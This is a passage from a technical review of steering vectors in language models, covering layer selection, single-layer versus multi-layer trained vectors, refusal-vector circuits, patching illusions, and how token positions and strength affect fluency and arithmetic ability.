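The other answer to the problem of several layers is to use only one and to find it without much searching. *Sweep Less, Steer More* proposes a simple score for this, the discriminability index $d'$. At each layer, it projects the recorded states onto the difference of means and compares the gap between the two groups with their spread:

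$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If the group means are 2 apart at one layer and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4. If the means are 6 apart at a later layer and the standard deviations are 3, $d'$ is only 2, although the difference vector is three times as long. Hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so it is useful to have a measure that ignores their overall length. Computing $d'$ also takes almost no extra compute, because it needs only the states used to calculate the vector.

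The experiments covered five behaviours in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour and model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

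For written answers, the result depends on which states go into the average:

| States used for the vector | Recovered by the top layer | Recovered by the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some failures don't show in these medians. With vectors from whole responses, steering the top three layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for survival instinct from 0.23 to 0.50, while steering the best layer raised it to 0.76. On multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the same model did slightly worse with steering at the chosen layer than with no steering. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 written answers per behaviour.

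A layer with a high $d'$ separates the two groups well. It is often also a good place to intervene, though not always, so choosing a layer by $d'$ avoids most of the search, at least for extracted vectors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tests only extracted vectors and does not compare its chosen layer with an edit at several layers.

PIVOT's preference pairs would supply the recorded states needed to compute $d'$, and both works use Qwen3.5-9B. One could rank the layers by $d'$ for each tutor move, train a separate vector at each of the top three with PIVOT's loss, and search over strengths for each vector. If training twelve layers together still gave much better results than these single-layer vectors, the case for joint training would be much stronger than it is from the comparison with layer 20.

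## What vectors trained at different layers do inside the model

PIVOT's experiments did not settle whether vectors at twelve layers beat the best vector at one. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained a separate vector for every layer of two models, compared the results with those from vectors trained at all layers together, and then examined what the vectors do inside the network.

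### Every layer on its own

The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32. Layers are numbered from 0 in both. Each vector started at zero, and the model added it to the residual stream at the output of its layer. Each training update used a verifiable reward, computed from 16 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.

Sinii and colleagues then measured average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to university level, using both sampling and greedy decoding. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, as in training, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

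| | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | unclear |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

With sampling, no single layer scores as high as the full set, although the best ones come close. With greedy decoding, four of Qwen's middle layers (12, 14, 15 and 17) each score slightly higher than all 28 together. Several Llama layers also seem to beat the full set, but that comparison is unreliable because the greedy score reported for Llama's all-layer vectors looks like a copying mistake. It is identical to the sampled score on every benchmark, including the error margins.

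Sinii and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the best token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling picks another token about once in 100 tokens. At 0.999, this happens about once in 1,000. A solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so these departures accumulate. If they are right, a single vector makes the right kind of change but cannot by itself concentrate enough probability on the best token.

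The accuracy scores are consistent with this. Qwen's all-layer score hardly changes with the decoding method, while the score for the vector at layer 15 rises from 39.2 with sampling to 43.9 without it. But any conclusion about entropy is an inference from accuracy, since Sinii and colleagues do not report the entropies.

The table also shows that greedy decoding, without any vector, raises the untrained Llama by 9.8 points, about 70% of the 14.1 points that the all-layer vectors add under sampling. For Qwen, the share is a little over a third. A good part of the gain from the additional layers may therefore come from raising the probability of tokens that the model already ranked highest.

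This is better evidence on the number of layers than PIVOT's comparison with layer 20, because each single-layer vector was trained separately. Using all the layers gives an advantage of 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.1 in Llama, but the advantage in Qwen disappears with greedy decoding. The comparison slightly favours the single layers, because the best one in each column was picked by its score on the test problems. The error margins cover only variation across three rounds of evaluation, not across repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring layers means little.

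Some differences between neighbouring layers are too large to be noise. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21 under sampling, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the hidden state before attention. A vector trained just after that step largely recovered the lost accuracy. A researcher who tested only layer 24 would have wrongly concluded that steering at one layer works far worse than steering at many.

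### What happens to a shift on its way up

Since many layers gave similar scores, an early vector might simply turn into a later layer's vector as it travels up the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues ran texts with and without the vector $s_i$ from layer $i$ and subtracted the hidden states at each later layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_{\ell,i}(x) = h^{(\ell)}(x; s_i) - h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

They compared this shift with two directions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. One direction was the average shift over all tokens, which tests whether the vector has a consistent effect. The other was the vector that training had found at layer $\ell$ itself. For Qwen's layer 5 vector, the results were:

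| Measured at layer | 6 | 10 | 15 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average shift | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Similarity to that layer's own vector | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The shift becomes less uniform from token to token but keeps a common direction, which is only weakly similar to the vectors trained at later layers. A cosine similarity of 0.13 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but it means that the component along those vectors makes up less than 2% of the shift's squared length. Llama shows much the same pattern.

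In Qwen, the shift that arrives at layer 10 points mostly in a different direction from the layer 10 vector. This complicates the double-counting explanation, that vectors at two layers overshoot because they measure the same shift. Adding separately trained vectors could still overshoot at the output, but Sinii and colleagues do not report trying it.

Orthogonal vectors can also produce the same behaviour. Earlier work had found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, requiring each to be orthogonal to those already found. None performed as well as the original vector, and accuracy fell with each new one.

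We would expect such a decline if accuracy depended only on how far the state moves along one direction $g$. The squared similarities of orthogonal vectors to $g$ can add up to at most 1, so if the first vector has a similarity of 0.8, the next can have at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$. A longer second vector could move the state just as far along $g$, but it would work as well only if the extra movement in other directions did no harm.

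Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. The retraining makes it unlikely that early vectors work by becoming the later ones. But averaged over tokens, the shifts that vectors at layers 0 to 26 produce in Qwen's final hidden state have pairwise similarities of at least 0.75. It may be more accurate to say that these vectors affect the output in similar ways through different mechanisms. The exception is the vector at the last layer, whose shift has a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

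### The last layer promotes an opening word

The vector trained at layer 27, Qwen's last layer, adds about the same amount to a given token's score at every step of the answer, as does the tutoring vector that Lee and colleagues trained at a last layer. Yet under sampling, the layer 27 vector closes about half the gap between the untrained and the fully fine-tuned model.

Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the output matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, to find which tokens it promotes. The top token was "To". They also compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", nearly all at the first token of the answer.

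A vector that raises a token's score by the same amount at every position can still have most of its effect at one position, because the effect depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of "To" and nothing to the scores of other tokens, which multiplies the odds of "To" by about 20. At the start of a solution, where "To" might have a probability of 30%, its probability rises to about 90%. In the middle of a sentence, where it might start at 0.1%, it rises to only about 2%.

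Sinii and colleagues also tested the effect of the word "To" without the vector, by adding it to the end of each prompt and letting the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75% of the vector's gain. A solution that opens with "To" presumably goes on to lay out its steps ("To find the area, we first..."), but the experiment does not test why the word helps.

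The effect is weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector favours "Step" and "final", but it closes only about a fifth of the gap under sampling and adds almost nothing with greedy decoding. Putting "Step" at the end of the prompt helped with both decoding methods, and with greedy decoding it helped more than the vector. A plausible reason is that the word appears only once, while the vector keeps interfering for the rest of the solution. Training on a second dataset, open-s1, led to the same two words.

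### The next-to-last layer acts through the feed-forward part

In Qwen, a vector at layer 26 passes through one more layer than the last-layer vector and gains 7.5 points more under sampling. To find the source of this difference, Sinii and colleagues made the vector bypass all or part of layer 27. When it bypassed the whole layer, its effect was comparable to the last-layer vector's. When it bypassed attention but still reached the feed-forward part, it kept more than half of its gain.

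The remainder came from a single attention head, by a route that does not involve attention in the usual sense. A head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and it uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $u_j$ is the state at $j$ and $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, adding $s$ to every state gives

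$$\sum_j a_{ij}(u_j + s)W_V = \sum_j a_{ij}u_jW_V + sW_V$$

because the weights add up to 1. The extra term $sW_V$ is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. The vector could also have altered the weights, but feeding it into the parts of any one head that compute them had little effect. The head therefore only turns one constant vector into another and passes it to the feed-forward part. As a check, Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector directly between attention and feed-forward, and it reached 38.8, at least as good as the original's 36.9.

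In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain without attention, and no single attention head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention again did about as well as one trained before it (19.9 and 20.1). So in both models, a fixed vector can produce a similar gain without changing which tokens the model attends to.

The layer 26 vector in Qwen also promotes "To", among other tokens. In the example solutions that Sinii and colleagues show, it promotes "calculations" where the unsteered model would write "solution", and it favours line breaks and the marker that opens a Python comment. They suggest that this discourages the model from finishing early, but a few annotated passages are not enough to establish that. The best vectors are in the middle layers, whose effects remain unexplained.

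### Moving the vectors to a related model

If a vector amplifies something that the model's relatives share, it should work in them too. Sinii and colleagues took the all-layer vectors trained on one model and inserted them into others of the same family and size. These are the average scores for the larger Qwen2.5 models, with the vectors' source along the top:

| Model | No vectors | From the base model | From Instruct | From Math |
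|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Math | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |

Steering vectors transfer between models, but unevenly. The Math model's vectors give the base model most of the gain it would get from its own, while the base model's vectors help the Math model much less. The Instruct model loses a point with the Math vectors. This is −0.34 on the normalised scale that Sinii and colleagues use, which makes the loss look worse than it is because the Instruct model gains only 3 points from its own vectors.

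In the Llama results, the vectors' effect depended on the prompt format. With the format used for the base model, the base model's vectors raised the Instruct model's score from 3.3 to 17.0. With the Instruct model's usual format, it scored 11.8 without the vectors and 11.7 with them. Either the vectors mostly helped the model handle an unfamiliar format, or they work only in the format they were trained with. Neither explanation fits well with the idea of a general direction for mathematical reasoning.

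### Three refusal vectors at the same layer

The mathematics experiments keep the loss fixed and vary the layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) instead compares three vectors for steering refusal (declining a request) at a single middle layer in each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: a difference of means, a vector trained on next-token prediction, and one trained with the positive half of the RePS preference loss. All three steer refusal about equally well, but their directions differ, with pairwise similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

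Cheng and colleagues use activation patching to find the components that carry each vector's effect. This method copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Both runs process the same text, one with the vector and one without. They treat the network as a graph in which each connection leads from one component's output to a later component's input, and estimate how much each connection contributes to the steered model choosing its token over the unsteered model's. Actually patching up to 200,000 connections would take too long, so they approximate the results with gradients. They average the estimates over all positions in the answers where the two models choose different tokens.

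They then keep the strongest connections as a circuit, reset all the others to their unsteered values, and measure how much of the effect survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two tokens' scores, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole steered model and $\emptyset$ is the unsteered one. If the difference is −4 without steering, 6 with it and 4.5 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is $8.5/10 = 0.85$, which is the paper's threshold. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reach it.

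The circuits of the three vectors overlap by roughly 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. The few connections that differ could still be the important ones, so Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector while allowing only another vector's circuit to carry the effect. Most of the effect survived in every combination, whereas random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10% of it.

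Blocking particular routes gave a result close to the one for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues did this with the difference-of-means vector in the same two models and in Qwen3 8B:

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to the attention weights | 8.8% |
| All changes to the value vectors | 64.0% |
| The vector's own contribution to the value vectors | 47.0% |
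| The vector's own contribution to the feed-forward inputs | 45.2% |

The trained vectors probably use the same routes, since few of their strongest connections lead to the parts of a head that compute attention weights. In Gemma, the vector trained on next-token prediction looks like gibberish through the logit lens, but after one head's value matrix has transformed it into the constant term $sW_V$, the top tokens include "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prevention". That head gives similar words for all three vectors. The evidence is uneven, because Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed tokens by hand and the full lists for some other heads are very noisy.

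The three vectors also share some important coordinates. Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the coordinates to zero in Gemma, and more in the other models, without losing much of the effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped across the vectors more than expected by chance.

Vectors with rather different directions can thus act through the same components. The overlap may be overstated, because some of the responses used to train the two learned vectors came from a model steered with the difference-of-means vector, so training rewarded the learned vectors for reproducing that vector's effects. The study also covers only one behaviour at one layer per model, and it examines the feed-forward parts only briefly. Refusal may be a special case, since many models decline in nearly the same words every time. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) conjectures that this repetition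 in the training data helps create the refusal direction.

### The shortcut problem

A loss on the output rewards a result but doesn't specify how the vector should produce it. Researchers then name the vector after the result, such as a reasoning, refusal or honesty vector, but the name may not describe the mechanism. For example, Qwen's last-layer vector mostly makes the model write "To", even though it was trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of mathematics problems and doubled the model's accuracy under sampling.

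Extracted vectors avoid this problem because they come from a measured difference between hidden states. But a direction that separates two sets of texts does not necessarily control the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept correctly but suppress it when added to the hidden state. Conversely, a trained vector that controls a behaviour may not correspond to anything the model uses to represent that behaviour.

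*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a tiny network to show how changing activations along a direction can have an effect that the network never produces along that direction on its own. In a version with simple weights, an input $x$ gives three hidden units the values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The network normally computes its output through $h_3$ alone, because $h_1$ follows the input but does not affect the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

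Suppose the input is 1, with hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$, and we patch in values from the input 3, with hidden state $(3, 0, 3)$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by 2 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, giving $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes $2 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3, but only because the patch activated the dormant second unit. Copying the first two units completely gives $(3, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1, so the patch's effect doesn't show that this direction carried the information.

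This also happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the score difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it slightly. Checking for unusually large edits would not catch such cases, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two states. A steering vector is even less constrained, because its values do not have to come from any real hidden state.

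How much it matters that a vector uses a dormant route depends on the vector's purpose. Other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A teacher who wants a tutoring model to give more hints has no reason to care whether the vector uses such a route. It does matter to anyone who treats the vector as evidence of how the model represents a concept, or who expects it to keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

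### What the tests can show

Patching can identify the components that carry a vector's effect, but it cannot by itself show that the unsteered model uses them for the same purpose. Cheng and colleagues' circuits share this limit because they come from comparing steered runs with unsteered ones. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state at the same place can give a useful warning, as in the tiny network, but *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even a direction that passed its original validation had a larger effect than the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching along the rest. In the example, this leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, and the effect vanishes because $h_2$ is zero for every input. A remaining effect would have been evidence against the illusion.

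Orthogonal retraining tests only whether a vector is replaceable. If a second vector at right angles to the first works equally well, neither is the unique direction for the behaviour. If the second does worse, as in Qwen, the original direction is special for that loss, but it may still be a shortcut, since a direction that promotes "To" could easily outperform a vector orthogonal to it.

Adding a token prefix tests for one specific shortcut, takes little compute and needs no access to hidden states. If the prefix reproduces most of a vector's gain, little remains for a deeper explanation to account for. If it doesn't, that rules out only that prefix. The opening word doesn't explain all of the gain from Qwen's vector at layer 16, the best single layer under sampling, because the untrained model reaches about 25 with "To" and the steered model reaches 40. Sinii and colleagues could separate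 the first word's effect from the rest by retraining the layer 16 vector with "To" already in every prompt. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the first word.

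## Token positions and strength: how fluency is lost or kept

The vector trained at Qwen's last layer had most of its effect on the first word of the answer, but it was also added to every later token. Many steering methods likewise edit every token, including those where the edit no longer helps, and each edit moves a hidden state away from what the model would have computed. The damage depends on which tokens are edited and how strongly.

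### How an edit reaches later tokens

A full-sequence edit changes the hidden states of the prompt and of every generated token. The model picks each new token from an edited state and appends it to the text, so an odd choice becomes part of the context for later tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as the strength grows or the edits accumulate, the hidden states can drift away from natural ones in length or direction, and the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

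A prompt-only edit affects generated tokens through attention, without editing their states directly. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query computed from the current token with a key from each token so far. The keys and value vectors of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores and reuses them. If an edit changes a prompt token's state at layer 10, the layers above compute altered keys and values from it, and attention uses these for every later token. An edit to the last prompt token also affects the first token of the answer directly, because the model predicts that token from the last prompt token's final state.

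As with Qwen's layer 26 vector, adding $s$ to every state adds the constant $sW_V$ to a head's output. If the edit covers only the positions in $P$, and we ignore any change in the weights, the gain is

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in P} a_{ij}\Big)\, sW_V$$

A token that gives 10% of its attention to the edited positions receives a tenth of the constant. The effect may therefore weaken in longer contexts. If a head spread its attention evenly, four edited tokens would get 20% of it in a context of 20 tokens but only 0.4% in a context of 1,000.

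Editing a few prompt tokens is an old idea. Turner and colleagues added their vectors only at the start of the prompt, over as many positions as the vectors covered. ReFT edits the first few and last few tokens of the prompt.

### The same vector on fewer tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, isolate the effect of position by varying only which tokens receive the vector, while keeping the layer, direction and strength fixed. They build the vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into many features, few of which are active at once. One of their rules for choosing tokens uses a running average of how far each state falls short of the desired direction. The further recent tokens have fallen short, the more likely the next one is to receive the vector.

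These are the results for a vector against toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, tested on ordinary instructions:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs | Preferred to the unsteered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Half, chosen by the running average | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |

Steering a random half of the tokens avoids about 60% of the rise in perplexity, and choosing the half by the running average avoids nearly all of it. Steering fewer tokens still keeps most of the effect. When Eshraghi and colleagues used the same rule to induce fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens produced 89 to 92% of the shift produced by steering all of them.

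How much fluency is lost also depends on the model. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports that steering GPT-2 away from toxicity at a constant strength of 1.5 or more made nearly all its output incoherent, while steering it only under certain conditions largely kept the text fluent. A Gemma model mostly stayed fluent either way.

### Choosing the strength after training

The other way to limit the damage is to lower the strength, but the right value varies. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), a strength of 1 was enough to make answers safe, while making the model answer in Chinese or give unsafe answers took much more. Researchers therefore usually train a direction first and then search for a strength for each vector separately. The search, called factor selection because the strength is also known as the steering factor, has four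 steps:

1. List the candidate strengths. For the Gemma 2 models, a common list has 14 values from 2 to 50.
2. At each strength, generate answers to a small set of instructions with the vector switched on.
3. Let a judge model score the answers.
4. Keep the strength with the highest average score.

The result depends heavily on the instructions in step 2. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues repeated the search with RePS vectors in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they randomly split ten test instructions in half, chose the strength on one half and scored the vector on the other. The average score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on the split, on the AxBench scale of 0 to 2. Choosing the strength and scoring the vector on all ten instructions gave 1.022. That figure is too high because the best of 14 noisy averages is partly luck, so it doesn't show how much a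 better choice of strength would raise the score. The split alone moves the score by as much as 0.075, which is enough to change the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

Factor sampling, which RePS also uses, addresses the problem during training by picking a random strength at each step, so the vector has to work over a range of strengths. This improves the vectors and makes their scores less variable, but researchers still have to search for the final strength separately. They choose the list of training strengths so that the scaled vector is about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, and a poor choice can lower scores. In Qwen2.5 32B, vectors trained by imitation scored about 0.41 with strengths from 60 to 600, roughly half their score with strengths from 20 to 200.

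### Training the strength with the direction

Bao and colleagues instead use gradient descent to train the strength jointly with the direction, at one layer. It is difficult to train both at a reasonable pace.

The edit adds $z = \alpha v$ to the hidden state. If one training step changes the strength by $\Delta\alpha$ and the direction by $\Delta v$, the edit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Delta\alpha\, v + \alpha\,\Delta v + \Delta\alpha\,\Delta v$$

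The first term comes from the strength alone, the second from the direction alone and the third from both. Bao and colleagues require that each term's order of magnitude stay the same as the model's width $n$ grows. Otherwise, in a wide model, one of the two parameters would stop contributing or the edit would grow without bound.

They use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that every number moves by roughly its learning rate. A step therefore changes $\alpha$ by about $\eta_\alpha$ and each coordinate of $v$ by about $\eta_v$. The coordinates of the third term then have a size of about $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$, which stays constant as $n$ grows only if

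$$\eta_\alpha\,\eta_v = \Theta(1)$$

where $\Theta(1)$ means a quantity that neither grows nor shrinks with $n$. The learning rates must be reciprocal in scale: if one grows with the width, the other has to shrink by the same factor.

The other two terms constrain the starting values. The first is about $\eta_\alpha$ times a coordinate of $v$ in size. After a few steps, that coordinate is about as large as its starting value or $\eta_v$, whichever is larger. If the starting value is no larger in scale than $\eta_v$, the first term is also of size $\eta_\alpha\eta_v$, which the rule keeps constant. By the same argument, the starting strength must be no larger in scale than $\eta_\alpha$.

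This leaves open how fast each rate should grow or shrink. Bao and colleagues settle it by using Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that draws each coordinate of $v$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/n$, so the coordinates have a size of about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. They start the strength at $\beta\sqrt{n}$ and scale $\eta_v$ with $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\eta_\alpha$ with $\sqrt{n}$, where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants to tune.

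Suppose $n$ is 4,096, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 64, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The strength starts at 64 and the coordinates of $v$ at about $1/64$, so the edit changes each coordinate of the hidden state by about 1. If both learning rates were 0.01, a step in the strength would change each coordinate of the edit by 0.00016 and a step in the direction would change it by 0.64, so the strength would hardly change during training. With a rate of 6.4 for the strength and 0.0016 for the direction, a step in either changes each coordinate by about 0.1. In a model four times as wide, the rule doubles the first rate and halves the second, which keeps both changes at about 0.1.

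The argument covers how the settings should change with width but not their actual values, so Bao and colleagues still searched for them. In the final settings for the two Gemma models, the strength's learning rate ranged from 0.1 to 20, the direction's was 0.04 or 0.08, and the product of the two varied 200-fold. Because the researchers retuned the settings for each model, the experiments don't directly test whether the rule carries over between widths. The experiments do show that the strength generally needs a fairly large starting value and learning rate.

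Joint training still requires a search, but only once per layer and model instead of once per vector. Bao and colleagues calculate that it needs up to 768 extra tuning runs at the start and saves 14 runs for each vector, so it requires fewer runs overall after about 55 vectors. They assume that a training run takes as much compute as testing one strength. Joint training also generally improved the vectors' scores on AxBench.

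### Editing four prompt tokens

With the strength trained, Bao and colleagues compared different positions for the edit, using ten concepts per model. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, and the overall score also counts fluency and how well the answer follows the instruction:

| Edited tokens | Overall, Gemma 2 9B | Concept, Gemma 2 9B | Overall, Qwen2.5 32B | Concept, Qwen2.5 32B |
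|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First four | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores, so a concept can dominate an answer without any edit to the answer's tokens. But that edit also changes all the tokens that carry the user's instruction, and the answers followed the instruction less well. The first few tokens are mostly formatting markers, which later tokens attend to very little, apart from the start-of-text token. The last few come right before the answer and influence it strongly. Editing two tokens at each end gave the best balance in all three models, but its lead was only 0.03 over editing four at each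 end in the two larger models and 0.01 over editing the last four in Gemma 2 2B. Each score is also the best from a grid of training settings, which makes such small gaps unreliable.

A full-sequence vector cannot simply be restricted to these four tokens. Training finds different directions for the two kinds of edit, with cosine similarities below 0.25. The two vectors also affected attention differently in the one example that Bao and colleagues examined, where Gemma 2 2B was given a question about baking a cake. With the full-sequence vector, tokens attended mainly to the start-of-text token, and in three of the eight heads at the next layer they almost stopped attending to the content of the instruction. The prompt-only vector left the attention patterns largely intact. In the refusal experiments, blocking all changes to the attention weights removed less than a tenth of the steering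 effect. If that also holds for these vectors, the disrupted attention may be mostly a harmful side effect.

Prompt-only steering also takes less computation, but the saving hardly matters in practice. For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the model adds the vector 4 times instead of 148. Even the full-sequence edit increases the model's computation by well under a thousandth of a per cent.

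### What happens to arithmetic

Judges' fluency scores can miss a loss of ability, so Bao and colleagues also tested the steered models on shortened versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, the collection of school word problems. They averaged the accuracy over 50 concepts. Each vector was pushing the model to mention its concept while the model worked on the problems, and the prompting baseline asked for the concept in words. The vectors below come from joint training of strength and direction with the next-token loss:

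| Method | tinyGSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | tinyGSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | tinyGSM8K, Qwen2.5 32B | tinyMMLU, Gemma 2 2B | tinyMMLU, Gemma 2 9B | tinyMMLU, Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% | 53.7% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| Full-sequence vector | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 41.1% |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% | 52.9% | 55.4% | 58.4% |

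The full-sequence vectors almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. The prompt-only vectors reduced it much less, though still more than prompting did. The choice of loss mattered far less than the choice of positions. With the positive half of the RePS loss, the models solved 4 to 7% of the word problems under full-sequence vectors and 50 to 79% under prompt-only vectors.

The scoring exaggerates the losses somewhat. Some concepts concern programming, and a model steered towards them sometimes wrote a correct Python program instead of working out the number, which Bao and colleagues counted as wrong. Prompting also lowered accuracy, so part of the loss comes from asking for two things at once.

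These vectors were all trained by gradient descent, so training alone does not protect a model's abilities. The loss does not reward correct arithmetic, so a vector can fit the 72 short training answers for its concept while disrupting long calculations. Editing every token does not always cause such damage, since the reward-trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues acted throughout the solution and improved the models' mathematics. The damage seems to depend on the combination of positions and training target. All the vectors in this comparison act at a single layer, so the comparison does not show whether spreading the edit over several layers would reduce or increase the damage.

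### Long prompts and forbidden concepts

The arithmetic problems came with five worked examples, which made the prompts about 1,000 tokens long. Judges also scored how well the concept appeared in the answers. In Qwen2.5 32B, the prompt-only and full-sequence vectors both had concept scores of 1.02, so the prompt-only vectors kept most of the model's arithmetic while steering just as strongly. In the Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors steered much more weakly. They scored 0.33 in the 2-billion-parameter model, against 1.18 for the full-sequence vectors, and 0.51 against 0.96 in the 9-billion-parameter model. These smaller models probably kept some of their arithmetic because the steering was weaker.

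The fluency scores barely reflected the damage. Qwen2.5 32B solved 6.6% of the problems with the full-sequence vectors and 78.2% with the prompt-only ones, but the judge's fluency scores were 1.19 and 1.28. The instruction-following scores differed more, at 1.19 and 1.91.

Lowering the strength is an obvious alternative to editing fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues tried the full-sequence vectors at 80% and 50% of their trained strength. They measured how well steering survived when the user's instruction forbade the concept, for example by asking for places to visit in November without any mention of night-time. The table gives the average accuracy on the two benchmarks and the overall steering score, from 0 to 2, under such instructions:

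| Method | Accuracy, Gemma 2 9B | Score when forbidden, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 32B | Score when forbidden, Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence, full strength | 31.4% | 0.79 | 23.9% | 0.91 |
| Full-sequence, 80% | 49.8% | 0.33 | 42.1% | 0.67 |
| Full-sequence, 50% | 73.3% | 0.12 | 72.4% | 0.15 |
| Prompt-only | 61.9% | 0.58 | 68.3% | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 75.4% | 0.08 | 78.6% | 0.13 |

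At half strength, the full-sequence vectors preserved more ability than the prompt-only vectors in both of these models, but they had almost no effect when an instruction forbade the concept. At 80% strength, they were worse than the prompt-only vectors on both measures. No tested strength of the full-sequence vectors did as well as the prompt-only vectors on both measures at once.

Bao and colleagues did not report how well the half-strength vectors steer under ordinary instructions, where they might be good enough, and they did not vary the strength of the prompt-only vectors. Resistance to the user's instructions helps a developer who wants to enforce a rule, but a user who asks for an answer without the Golden Gate Bridge would see it as a fault.

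### A strength that depends on the hidden state

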